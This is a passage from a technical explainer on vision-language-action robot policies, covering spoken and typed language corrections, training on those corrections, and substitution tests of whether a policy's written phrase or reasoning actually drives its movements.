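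An operator can only get movements that the action stage can produce. In an example from Belkhale and colleagues, an operator asks for "move arm left" to bring an oatmeal packet over a bowl, but the arm overshoots. The operator can then ask for "move arm right", but the arm may overshoot again, and steering it by remote control would have been quicker. They rarely saw this on tasks similar to those in the training data, but it became more likely as tasks differed more from that data.

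### Spoken corrections on longer tasks

At about the same time, *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested spoken corrections on a two-armed robot. Every four seconds, a high-level policy chooses a phrase from its training data, and a separate low-level policy computes the movement from that phrase, the camera images and the joint positions. To correct the robot, a person says "stop" and then gives a new instruction, which goes directly to the low-level policy.

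The phrases range from language motions, such as "move the left arm towards me", to longer instructions, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". Shi and colleagues contrast this with RT-H, whose corrections they describe as limited to a fixed set of spatial movements. With the wider vocabulary, the low-level policy needs demonstrations of every kind of correction. Operators collected these by speaking each instruction aloud before carrying it out. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary step and another for a correction. This let a program find the faulty movement before each correction and remove it from the training data, since the robot might otherwise have learned to make the mistake first.

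The team ran 20 attempts per test on three tasks: packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag; filling a bag with trail mix; and wiping sweets off a plate. People with no background in computer science or robotics gave the corrections. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the uncorrected policy completed the whole task, and how many percentage points corrections added. The gains are ranges because the team measured each stage of a task.

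| Task | Whole task, no corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects | 0 | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix with three ingredients | 20 | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 60 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The smallest gains amount to three attempts out of 20, which could easily be luck, but all three tasks improved at every stage.

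Even with a person's live corrections, the robot failed to pack all three objects at least half the time, because it never succeeded by itself and the corrections raised its success rate by at most 50 percentage points. One reason is that the task is long. It takes three grasps and three insertions, and if each worked 85 per cent of the time, the robot would complete all six in only 38 per cent of attempts. Another is that the tape holder left just 2 mm of clearance.

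Developers can compare the success rate with and without a person's phrases to see which part of the policy to improve next. With a person's phrases, RT-H's success rate rose from 40 per cent to nearly perfect, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong phrase. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the policy trained on corrections came close to the success rate with live corrections, but both remained far from perfect. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy. The comparison only roughly separates errors in choosing phrases from errors in carrying them out, because a person can also choose a poor phrase or react too late.

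### A model that revises its own commands

When no person is available to watch the robot, a model could supply the corrections. Shi and colleagues tried this in 2024 by giving GPT-4V a description of the task and a list of useful corrections. Its reasoning sounded plausible but was often wrong about the scene. For example, it generated instructions to lower a gripper that was already touching the table, and to release a sponge while most of it was still outside the bag.

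Gemini 3.0 did much better in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. Before each new command, it received the images and commands from the run so far. Its prompt described the strengths and weaknesses of each command style and asked it to work out what the robot should do next and which style would best get it done. It could therefore see that a command had failed and try a different kind:

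- Gemini pointed to a banana, but the robot went for the wrong one. Gemini then used motion commands to guide the arm to the right.
- "Lift the mushroom up" failed, as did a command to move down and close the gripper. Gemini then gave the mushroom's position in the image so that the robot could attempt a more precise grasp.
- The robot kept mistaking a vegetable for a hammer. Gemini noticed that the gripper was also too low, and told it to "move right and up to the hammer handle".

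When Gemini had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, the robot completed 78 per cent of the scored steps instead of 84. That difference could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about four points. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they can't be compared with the success rates above. The experiment doesn't measure how much the history helped, because every version with Gemini had it, including the one restricted to subtasks. The evidence that Gemini learns from its failures therefore comes only from individual runs.

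Gemini sometimes failed to find a command that would have worked. For example, after putting an object down, the robot might pick it up again even though Gemini had given the correct next step. Chen and colleagues say that a command to move away without grasping would help, but that Gemini has difficulty finding it. Gemini also has to learn how the robot tends to behave afresh in each run, because the history doesn't change either model's weights. The researchers suggest using reinforcement learning to train the high-level model on the outcomes of its commands, so that it retains what it learns between runs.

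ECoT writes a plan, a subtask and a motion phrase before each action, so it offers more places to make a correction than RT-H does. Unlike in RT-H, however, a correction can contradict the text left unchanged. If a person replaces "move left" with "move right" but leaves a subtask that refers to an object on the left, the action stage receives both. A developer should therefore correct the highest level that is wrong and have the model rewrite everything below it.

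### Training the phrase stage on corrections

To train RT-H on corrections, Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected episodes for each of the eight tasks and discarded the failed ones. They kept the phrases the operators had entered in these 240 episodes, along with the matching images and task instructions.

The team trained only the phrase stage on the corrections. They reasoned that the action stage had already turned the corrected phrases into movements that completed the task, so RT-H only had to learn when to choose those phrases. But the two stages share one set of weights, so training one can change the other. The team therefore kept training both on the original demonstrations. They kept the earlier training mixture but cut the phrase and action queries from 25 to 23 per cent each to make room for 4 per cent of corrections.

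Four per cent sounds small, but the demonstration data was about 300 times larger than the correction data. The chance of the model seeing a given correction, compared with a given demonstration example, was therefore

$$\frac{4 / 1}{23 / 300} \approx 52.$$

In other words, each correction appeared about 50 times as often.

The team called the resulting policy RT-H-Intervene. In a variant, RT-H-InterveneAction, they trained both stages on the corrected episodes. For comparison, operators using virtual-reality equipment took over the arm whenever RT-2 went wrong, again collecting 30 successful episodes per task. The team then trained RT-2 on the operators' movements with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), an existing method that gives extra weight to the moments when a person intervened. The success rates are in per cent.

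| Policy | Form of correction | What trained on the corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H-Intervene | phrases | phrase stage | 40 | 63 |
| RT-H-InterveneAction | phrases | both stages | 40 | about 49 |
| RT-2-IWR | remote control | the whole flat policy | 25 | 13 |

Belkhale and colleagues report improvements of 60 to 70 points on opening and closing the pistachio jar, so these two tasks seem to account for much of RT-H-Intervene's average gain. Error measures on different parts of the dataset stayed stable, so performance on other data didn't appear to decline.

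Training both stages may have helped less because RT-H's own action stage produces the movements during a phrase correction. When that stage trains on them, it learns to imitate its own movements, including any weak ones, instead of a skilled operator's. In closing the jar, for instance, some of the recorded movements after the robot grasped the lid were very small, and the retrained policy then barely moved at that point.

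*Yell At Your Robot* avoids this risk by keeping the low-level policy frozen. This is simpler there because the two policies are separate networks. Its training data also includes the two seconds before each interruption, to allow for the person's reaction time. The high-level policy's demonstrations already contained corrections, but it rarely issued any before this training. Afterwards it began to issue instructions to "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp, or to "wiggle" an object caught on the bag.

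### Does the comparison favour phrases?

The difference between RT-H-Intervene and RT-2-IWR is unlikely to be due to chance. If each policy made 80 attempts, as in the main comparison, RT-H's gain of 23 points has a $z$ of about 2.9, RT-2's loss of 12 points has a $z$ of about 1.9, and the 35-point difference between the two changes has a $z$ of about 3.6. The gain of 9 points for RT-H-InterveneAction is much less certain, with a $z$ of about 1.1.

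The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Belkhale and colleagues say that RT-H outperforms IWR by 50 per cent, meaning the 50-point gap between their final success rates of 63 and 13 per cent. RT-H was already 15 points ahead before any corrections. Comparing how much each method improved, as the team also does, removes this lead from the figures but not its other effects. RT-2 never succeeded on four of the eight tasks, so its operators may have had to demonstrate long stretches of movement, while RT-H's operators often had only one or two stages to fix.

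The remote-control data may also have been unusually hard to learn from. A person using virtual-reality equipment can move the arm very differently from the policy, and 30 episodes per task provide few examples of a new style of movement. The team gave these movements the same extra weight as the phrases. That weight, 50, may suit small changes of phrase but be too high for whole movements, and the team doesn't report trying others.

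Both policies also had only one round of correction. Such methods normally repeat the cycle of correction and retraining, because a retrained policy makes new mistakes that the first round couldn't cover. When Shi and colleagues repeated the cycle for bag packing, success rose with each round and approached the rate achieved with live corrections. More rounds might have helped RT-2 too.

A fairer test would start from one trained copy of RT-H and give two groups of operators equal time to correct it, one with phrases and the other by remote control. RT-H's labeller could turn the remote-control movements into phrases, so the phrase stage could train on either set while the action stage stayed fixed. This would show whether RT-H's advantage comes from how people give the correction or from training only the phrase stage. A third copy, trained on 30 more ordinary demonstrations per task, would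 show whether corrections help more than the same number of extra demonstrations.

The results so far support training the phrase stage first, without changing the action stage, if a policy succeeds when a person supplies the phrases. The training data should be those phrases. The team tested RT-H-Intervene only on tasks for which it had collected corrections, so there's little evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

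### A robot stuck on "close gripper"

RT-H-Intervene got worse on one task, placing the oatmeal packet in the bowl. It grasped the packet very often, but then kept predicting "close gripper" and never lifted it. The original RT-H occasionally got stuck in the same way. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that slightly too many examples of "close gripper" in the correction data made the problem worse.

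A hypothetical example shows how a slight bias could do this. Suppose the operator typed "close gripper" in all 30 corrected episodes, and the phrase stayed active for three steps after the fingers had closed. That would produce 90 images of a firmly held packet labelled "close gripper". At 50 times the normal weight, they count as much as 4,500 demonstration images. If the demonstrations include 1,500 similar images labelled "move arm up", the phrase stage will learn to give "close gripper" a probability of about 75 per cent. A policy that always outputs the most probable phrase will then keep choosing "close gripper", because the image stays the same.

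A developer can trace the fault in four steps:

1. **Read the log.** If "close gripper" repeats while the gripper's recorded position stays constant, the phrase is out of date.
2. **Type "move arm up" during a run.** If the arm lifts the packet, the action stage works and the fault is in the phrase stage. If the arm stays still, the action stage needs attention too.
3. **Check the correction data.** Count the phrases attached to images of a packet already in the gripper, and remove any "close gripper" labels from after the fingers stopped moving.
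4. **Add the missing correction.** Record new episodes in which the operator follows "close gripper" with "move arm up", then retrain and test all eight tasks again.

Belkhale and colleagues suggest the follow-up phrase in step 4, or more rounds of correction, but don't report testing either. Removing labels in step 3 would matter most if operators tend to leave a phrase running until the system next prompts them.

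A flat policy can also freeze after a grasp, but its log would contain only very small motor commands. The developer would have to work out whether the policy was still closing the gripper, had failed to track its progress in the task or had learned to pause there. RT-H's phrase immediately narrows down the possible causes. The phrase would have been less useful for diagnosing RT-H-InterveneAction's trouble with the jar lid, because it could be right while the arm barely moved.

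### When no existing phrase works

A correction can't help if the robot has never learned the movement it describes. In *Yell At Your Robot*, when an operator watching the robot wanted to give a correction the robot didn't know, the team recorded new demonstrations of that movement.

In *InSight*, Wang, Osterberg and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work for semantic primitives such as twisting and pouring. They used a vision-language model to divide ordinary demonstrations into segments with labels such as "close gripper" and "lift upward", then trained π0.5 on each segment separately, with the label as its instruction. The policy also learned to estimate how much of the current primitive it had completed, so it could stop at the end. It stopped correctly in all 16 tests, whereas a version trained on undivided demonstrations always continued with the rest of the task.

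Suppose this robot can pick up and place a bottle but has never poured from one. Gemini 3 Flash breaks the new task into primitives and compares them with a list of the primitives the robot has learned. Grasping and lifting are on the list, but "tilt bottle forward to pour" and "tilt bottle back upright" are missing. For each missing primitive, Gemini uses the camera images to choose one axis and a distance or angle, such as a forward tilt of 110 degrees. A simple controller carries out that motion, and π0.5 carries out the primitives it has already learned.

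Gemini compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether the task succeeded. If it did, the system saves the new segments. Once it has enough, π0.5 trains on the old and new primitives together and can then pour without the controller.

| New skill | Human demonstrations available | Successes in practice | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a block (simulated) | 150 of picking and placing | 246 of 479 | 75% |
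| Closing a drawer (simulated) | 50 of opening the drawer | 70 of 82 | 100% |
| Twisting off a bottle cap | 50 of picking and placing | 20 of 23 | 92% |
| Pouring from a bottle | the same 50 | 20 of 31 | 96% |

Practice took about 40 minutes for twisting and 85 minutes for pouring. Training for the block task used 150 human demonstrations, none of which showed a flip. A policy trained directly on human demonstrations of flipping did only slightly better, at 80 per cent. The robot also learned to sweep from demonstrations of scooping, and succeeded in all five tests.

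The robot could then combine the two bottle skills. In 20 of 25 attempts, it removed the cap, grasped the bottle again and poured out the contents. Nobody had demonstrated this full sequence of 14 primitives. If all the primitives were equally reliable, each would have to work about 98.4 per cent of the time to give that result. Wang and colleagues also tested the original picking and placing 15 times and found no decline in performance.

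InSight was compared with CaP-X, a system in which a vision-language model composes the motions anew each time. CaP-X used the same model and succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts at twisting, 16 per cent at pouring and 4 per cent at the combined task. However, this comparison overstates the effect of the final round of training. Before that round, when the simple controller was still performing the new motions, InSight had already completed 87 per cent of its practice attempts at twisting and 65 per cent at pouring. Most of its lead over CaP-X therefore came from a policy that could carry out the known primitives on command. The extra training made a clear difference only for pouring, and even that result is less certain because Gemini judged the practice attempts while a person judged the final tests.

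InSight still needs people to reset the scene between attempts, and each new primitive must be a movement along or around one axis. One axis is enough to tilt a bottle, but many useful motions combine several axes or depend on how hard the tool presses. Gemini can also choose the wrong axis, which was the main cause of failed practice attempts with the drawer.

Another limit is that the system finds gaps by looking for names missing from a list, so it can overlook a primitive that the robot has learned but performs badly in a new situation. In the drawer experiment, the robot had only learned to approach the handle of a closed drawer. When the drawer was open, the robot still reached the handle, but its estimate of progress became unreliable and it sometimes pushed the drawer partly shut before stopping. The team had to use Gemini to check regularly from the images whether the approach was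 complete. The arm that overshoots the bowl would pose the same problem, because "move arm left" is already on the list. The robot needs more demonstrations of stopping above a bowl.

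## Testing whether the phrase drives the action

If an operator replaces "move arm left" with "move arm down" and the arm lowers the lid, the phrase has steered the arm at that moment. In an ordinary run nobody replaces the phrase, so phrase and movement might match only because the stage that produces the phrase and the stage that produces the movement receive the same image. If the phrase doesn't influence the arm, the displayed phrase may stop matching the movement in an unfamiliar scene, and a supervisor won't be able to correct the arm by typing a better one.

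### Text that helps and text that is faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties of the text a policy writes before it acts. The text is *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selects the action. The policies in the paper drive cars, and their text describes the road, justifies a manoeuvre and names it, but the distinction applies equally to a robot arm.

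Text can be functional, meaning that it improves a policy's success rate, without being faithful, meaning that the actions follow it. It can also be faithful without being functional. The ECoT-Lite policies train on written reasoning but generate none when they act, and they had higher success rates than the flat policy they build on, so text can help through training alone. An arm may also follow its phrases exactly and fail because the phrases are bad. RT-H had a higher success rate than RT-2, which is evidence that its phrases are functional but does not show whether they are faithful.

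Foutter and colleagues also separate two kinds of faithfulness. A developer can assess *behavioural* faithfulness from recordings, by checking whether the text fits the scene and whether the movement fits the text. *Mechanistic* faithfulness requires the policy to use the text to compute the action. To test this, the developer has to change the text and see what happens to the action.

Their criterion covers text with several steps, $z_1$ to $z_K$, such as a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre. A policy is mechanistically faithful if, for any step $k$ and any replacement $z'$,

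$$P\left(a \mid o, z_1, \ldots, z_{k-1}, do(z_k = z')\right) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \ldots, z_K} P(z_{k+1}, \ldots, z_K \mid z')\,P(a \mid z_K)$$

The notation $do(z_k = z')$ means that someone replaces the policy's step $k$ with $z'$. The left side is the distribution of actions after that change, given the observation $o$ and the earlier steps. On the right, the policy writes the remaining steps from the replacement alone and computes the action from the last step alone. The sum covers the ways it might write those remaining steps, each weighted by its probability.

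Neither the observation nor the earlier text appears on the right, so they can affect the action only through the phrase. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image had led the policy to stay in its lane.

### Why RT-H fails the strict criterion

RT-H writes only one phrase, so there are no later steps to average over. With the instruction $g$ added, the criterion becomes

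$$\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z') = p(a \mid z') \quad \text{for every } o \text{ and } g.$$

RT-H's action stage doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the image and the instruction to set the speed, path and tilt. Policies that hide the instruction from the action stage remove one way to bypass the phrase, but that stage can still use the image.

A policy that met the condition would be of little use, because its movements for "move arm down" would have the same distribution in every scene, whether the lid was 10 cm above the jar or already touching it. Foutter and colleagues call the underlying assumption strong, but they adopt it partly because it lets them check each link in the text separately.

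A weaker criterion suits language motions better. Let $L(a)$ be the phrase that the labeller would assign to movement $a$. The phrase controls the direction of movement if, for any plausible replacement $z'$,

$$\Pr\left(L(a) = z' \mid do(z = z'), o, g\right) \approx 1.$$

The image can still set the speed and exact path, as long as the arm moves in the direction the phrase describes. A substitution test estimates the probability that the arm moves in that direction.

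### Why agreement is not enough

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always produces text and movement that are consistent with each other, provided the consistency checks are perfect. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can compute the action by a path that bypasses the text and still produce a rationalisation that is consistent with the movement.

The phrase and the action can agree in most steps even if the action stage ignores the phrase. Suppose the phrase stage predicts the operator's direction correctly in 97 per cent of steps, and an action stage that ignores the phrase also moves in the operator's direction in 97 per cent of steps. Each is wrong in only 3 per cent of steps, so the two must agree in at least 94 per cent. RT-H's training encourages this agreement because its labeller computes each phrase from the recorded action, so the two stages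 learn closely related outputs for the same image.

The proof that agreement is necessary also depends on words keeping their usual meaning. If a dataset labeled every leftward movement "move arm right" and every rightward movement "move arm left", the action stage could learn to depend entirely on the phrase, but the arm would move in the opposite direction from the one a person reads. Datasets with mixed reference frames can produce a milder version of this fault. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the policy ignores its phrases, since it may have learned the wrong meanings for them, and a substitution test can tell these two faults apart.

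### Measuring agreement

To measure the agreement rate, a developer runs the labeller on the movements the robot made and counts how often the result matches the phrase:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[L(a_t) = z_t\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, and the bracketed term is 1 when the phrases match and 0 when they don't. The thresholds and measuring window must match those the labeller used on the training data. Each movement must also be paired with the phrase that the action stage received for it. RT-H predicts its phrases one step ahead, so logging each phrase under the step when it was predicted would shift every pair by one step.

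An exact match is a strict standard, since a millimetre of movement can determine whether the labeller adds "and left". Reporting a second figure that counts only the main direction or gripper command helps. The developer should also record the commanded movement alongside the executed one, because when the lid presses against the rim, the action stage may correctly output a downward command while the arm stays still.

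A baseline is also necessary. If the developer shuffles the phrases among the steps and still finds 30 per cent agreement, that level of agreement comes from a few common phrases and is not evidence about individual steps.

### Substituting the phrase

A substitution test keeps the image and instruction fixed and changes only the phrase. Most of it can run on saved images, without moving a robot:

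1. Take images from many different episodes, because consecutive images are nearly identical.
2. Ask the phrase stage for its three most likely phrases for each image.
3. Discard alternatives whose main direction or gripper command is the same as in the top phrase.
4. Compute an action with the top phrase and with each remaining alternative.
5. Run the labeller on the new actions and count how often it returns the substituted phrase.

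For step 2, Belkhale and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs while the model generates text. Step 3 matters because an action stage could satisfy some pairs of candidates with almost the same movement. For one image, the candidates included "move arm forward" and "move arm down and forward".

The policy's own alternatives are better than arbitrary phrases because they fit the scene. If a developer substitutes "open gripper" while the arm is carrying a lid, that combination may never have appeared in training. If the action then stays the same, the developer can't tell whether the action stage ignores phrases in general or only strange ones. But plausible alternatives make an easy test, since the image already supports them. The developer should report results for second- and third-ranked phrases separately and check whether the action stage follows unlikely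 phrases less often.

Two controls prevent false positives. If the policy samples its actions at random, the developer should compute several actions with the same phrase to measure how much they vary. The developer should also reinsert the original phrase by the same method as the substitutes, to check whether the method itself changes the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which edited the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, ran the second control at one moment of one task. Reinserting the policy's own text changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest position component. The method had duplicated the markers around the text. The study didn't measure how this affected task success.

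Results from saved images cover only one step at a time. On the robot, a developer can keep a substituted phrase in place for a second or so in a clear workspace. The test then includes the new images that the arm's movement produces, which may cause the policy to return the arm to its original course.

### Deleting the phrase

Deleting the phrase tests how much the policy needs it. RT-H's action prompt always contains a current skill, so a blank there is unfamiliar input, and if the arm then behaves badly, the cause may be the odd prompt rather than the missing information. One remedy is to leave the phrase out of, say, a tenth of the training examples so the action stage learns to handle a blank. Another is to insert a phrase from an unrelated moment, which keeps the format but removes the useful content.

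The phrase may still influence the action even if deleting it changes nothing. An action stage could rely on the image when the phrase is missing but follow "move arm left" whenever it is present. A person could then correct the policy with phrases, even though it doesn't need them to act. Developers therefore need both tests.

### Repeating the tests in unfamiliar scenes

In familiar scenes, the image and the phrase usually imply the same movement, so it is hard to tell which one the action stage follows. Changing the scene makes the tests more informative, but some changes help much more than others.

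*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark. On average across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts when objects looked different and 94.5 per cent when the instruction was reworded, but in 27 per cent when objects were in new positions and 25 per cent when the task itself changed. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy can score well on the first two tests by repeating almost the same movements and largely ignoring what has changed.

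A developer should therefore move the jar or change the goal, since changing the tablecloth will reveal little. Lin and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test with images from opposite movements, and their policy usually failed to move as instructed.

### An invented comparison

In this invented example, a developer tests two policies that close jars equally often. The "image-led" policy's action stage relies almost entirely on the image, while the "phrase-led" policy's action stage takes its direction from the phrase. The developer tries 200 substitutions on each policy.

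| Test | Image-led policy | Phrase-led policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the familiar kitchen | 95% | 84% |
| Substituted phrase followed | 6% | 81% |
| Direction unchanged after deletion | 93% | 52% |
| Agreement in an unfamiliar kitchen | 68% | 82% |

The image-led policy has higher agreement in the familiar kitchen, where its display is a good forecast of the arm's motion. But when an operator types "move arm left" to keep the gripper away from a glass, the arm doesn't change direction in 94 of 100 cases. The forecast is also worse in the unfamiliar kitchen, because both of the policy's stages make more mistakes and make them at different moments.

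The phrase-led policy suits supervised work better, but the developer should find out why the movement and phrase disagree in 16 per cent of steps. The disagreement would be harmless if the labeller is calling slow approaches "stop", but it would matter if the phrase regularly changes too late. The developer also may not want the policy to follow every substituted phrase, because some of the 19 per cent it didn't follow might have pushed the gripper into the jar.

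### What RT-H's results establish

In 2024, Belkhale and colleagues ran something close to a substitution test by replacing RT-H's predicted phrase with the labeller's. On the simpler kitchen tasks, the action error fell from 24.9 to 17.9. They call this a 40 per cent gap because they measure it against the lower figure.

If the action stage had ignored the phrase, its actions and their error would have stayed the same. The drop is therefore good evidence that the phrase affects the action, although each published figure is the lowest across several saved versions of the model, so the two may not come from the same version. The replacement changes nothing when the predicted phrase was already right, so the effect in the other steps must be larger than the average. For example, if the predicted phrase was right in 70 per cent of steps (an invented figure), the error in the remaining steps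 would have to fall by about 23 on average to lower the overall error by 7.

However, the labeller computed each phrase from the action that the model then had to predict, so the phrase already contains information about that action. The test shows that the action stage can use such a hint, but not how it responds to a phrase that conflicts with the image, because the labelled phrase always describes something an operator did in that scene. A person correcting the robot may need it to follow a conflicting phrase.

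Live corrections come closer to the formal criterion, because a person overwrites the phrase while the policy runs. RT-H's near-perfect success with corrections would have been very unlikely if they had not affected the action stage. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports a similar result for ECoT, which uses longer text. Rewriting ECoT's reasoning once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

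But people choose when to correct a robot and use phrases that make sense in the scene, so their corrections are not a random sample of steps. An action stage could follow the phrase when the image leaves several movements open, and follow the image when it strongly suggests one. Such a policy would respond well to most corrections, even though the image would determine most of its movements in ordinary runs. Settling this for RT-H would require substituting phrases at randomly chosen steps, including steps where nothing was going wrong.

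### Experiments in which changed text changed behaviour

Experiments from 2026 edit the text of VLAs more systematically. That text is either several sentences of reasoning or a driving decision, so the numbers don't transfer directly to language motions.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene. A program replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 attempts.

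| Instruction | Reasoning | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5 |
| Object names swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Object names swapped | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because both use the same wrong instruction. In the last row, the reasoning was the only input that still identified the original goal, so the text must have influenced the action. Success improved on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points.

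The reasoning did not fully determine the policy's actions. The researchers had predicted that success would fall 5 to 15 points below the unedited policy's 97.3 per cent, but it fell 38 points below. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the arm directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have confused the policy. The comparison also changes two things, since it removes wrong reasoning and supplies correct reasoning. A condition with no reasoning would have separated the two effects.

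The researchers looked at five recordings of the stove task with swapped reasoning and a correct instruction. In two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and both times the robot moved toward it and failed the task. In the other three, the reasoning named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket or a moka pot, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed. Five recordings are few, but they suggest that the action stage follows the text when the image contains a matching object and otherwise follows the instruction or habit. A developer who tests only with absent objects could wrongly conclude that the text has no effect.

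In an earlier run over all four LIBERO suites, swapping the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the others. In those three suites, the policy can infer more of the task from the scene or from what the tasks have in common. In one of them, every task is to put an object in a basket. The same policy can therefore appear strongly or weakly dependent on its text, depending on how much of the task it can infer from the image.

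Another policy, GraspVLA, followed its reasoning text even more closely. The study cites a result from *TRAP* (2026), which paired GraspVLA's reasoning for one task with an instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94 per cent of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Experiments in which it made little difference

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested DeepThinkVLA in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, with a much less favourable result. They used LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with distracting objects and changed textures and lighting. In each condition, they replaced the reasoning in the same 100 episodes. "Reversed action" means, for instance, that "grasp" became "release".

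| Reasoning supplied | Success, per cent | Gripper commands changed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86 | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89 | 19.1 |
| Reversed grasp state | 87 | 26.7 |
| Wrong object | 87 | 25.8 |
| Wrong spatial relations | 88 | 24.2 |
| Reversed action | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, and the experiment is too small to rule out effects of up to about 10 points. The last column counts the edited stretches of movement in which the gripper command differed from the original run. The text did affect the action, but not in a useful way. Reversing "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did. No edit measurably changed how far the gripper moved towards the target object, and the average difference was at most 1.3 mm.

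A substitution test has to count movements in the substituted direction, because a developer who checks only whether the action changes would call this policy responsive to its text.

Karnik and colleagues also measured agreement in unedited runs. After the policy generated text describing an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved the right way in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the wrong way in 14.9 per cent and stayed within 2 mm in 76.1 per cent. A lack of movement doesn't always mean the text was unfaithful, because the policy generates new reasoning every ten steps and can reasonably describe a grasp while the gripper is still approaching the object. The wrong movements are harder to explain. When the reasoning specified a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

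The team then corrected the reasoning while the policy was writing it. A separate model, TRUST, estimated from the words so far how likely the finished text was to be correct, and made better continuations more likely if the estimate was low. As judged by another AI model, this raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding from 69 to 90 per cent. The share of gripper movements that matched the stated intention rose from 9 to 14 per cent. Yet task success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

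### Can both results be right?

The two studies disagree most directly on object names. Swapping them in the reasoning lowered success by about 21 points in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* but made no measurable difference in Karnik and colleagues' study. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this gap, because only LIBERO-Goal depends heavily on language and Karnik and colleagues drew on all four suites. The average loss across the four suites in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* is about 8 points, which is much harder to detect in 100 episodes. That is still slightly more than the loss of at most 5 points that Karnik and colleagues' data allow. Differences in how each team edited the text, or in the altered scenes, may explain the rest.

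Karnik and colleagues summarise the earlier study as showing that the actions are sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or sentence order. If so, the two studies agree on a point that matters for language motions, which consist mostly of direction words. The parallel is imperfect because many of the spatial terms in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning describe where objects are, as in "right-middle", rather than which way the arm should go.

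The length of the text may also matter. Wu and colleagues argue that a sentence about the task is only weakly linked to the next movement because it has to serve many successive movements. A language motion describes only the next moment, so its link to the movement could be tighter. This is a reason to expect better results from phrases like RT-H's, but only a substitution test on a policy that uses them can confirm it.

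### A driving policy that followed its text

Karnik and colleagues applied the same method to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. In one scene, the policy wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. The team substituted text about stopping for the arrow, and the planned path slowed towards a stop. The average distance between the best of six planned paths and the path the car drove fell from 8.8 to 2.0 metres.

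They then ran TRUST in a driving simulator. On 300 difficult clips, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Collisions fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent of clips. The driving policy did not change, so the difference in behaviour had to come through the text.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The team picked these clips because the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route, so a second run would probably go somewhat better anyway. An alternative method, which chose the best of four complete explanations, had the same advantage but didn't reduce collisions, so selection is less likely to explain the whole drop. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, which could be chance.

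Alpamayo's text also suits this kind of control because "Stop for the stop sign ahead" fits the scene and changes one clear quantity, the speed. This text is closer to a short phrase than DeepThinkVLA's description of several objects, but the two policies differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to the wording. Whether text drives the action depends on the policy and the task, so a developer has to test each new policy rather than rely on another's result.

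### Why the policy chose the phrase

If a policy passes all these tests, the arm moves left because of the displayed phrase "move arm left", and substituting another phrase changes the movement. The supervisor still doesn't know why the phrase stage chose "left", because that stage learned from labels that record movements but not the reasons for them.

To answer that question, the developer has to change the scene, because substituting phrases bypasses the phrase stage. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane once someone removes the tree from the image. In the kitchen, a developer who suspects that the arm is avoiding a cereal dispenser could remove the dispenser and see whether "move arm left" becomes "move arm forward".

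Each such test covers one suspected reason for the choice of phrase, and the developer has to think of that reason first. If the policy also writes a rationale, the developer can test the reason it gives, but the rationale may have had little effect on the choice of phrase, just as a phrase may have little effect on the movement.

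## Keeping the stated phrase and the movement in agreement

If a policy's text and movements often disagree, a developer can check each movement before the robot makes it, or train the policy to make the two match more often. The main experiments with both approaches used text more abstract than "move arm forward". SEAL, a run-time check, uses subtasks such as "pick up the soup", and the training method of Foutter and colleagues uses driving decisions and the reasons for them. CoRAct, a training method from October 2026, describes single movements, but in numbers.

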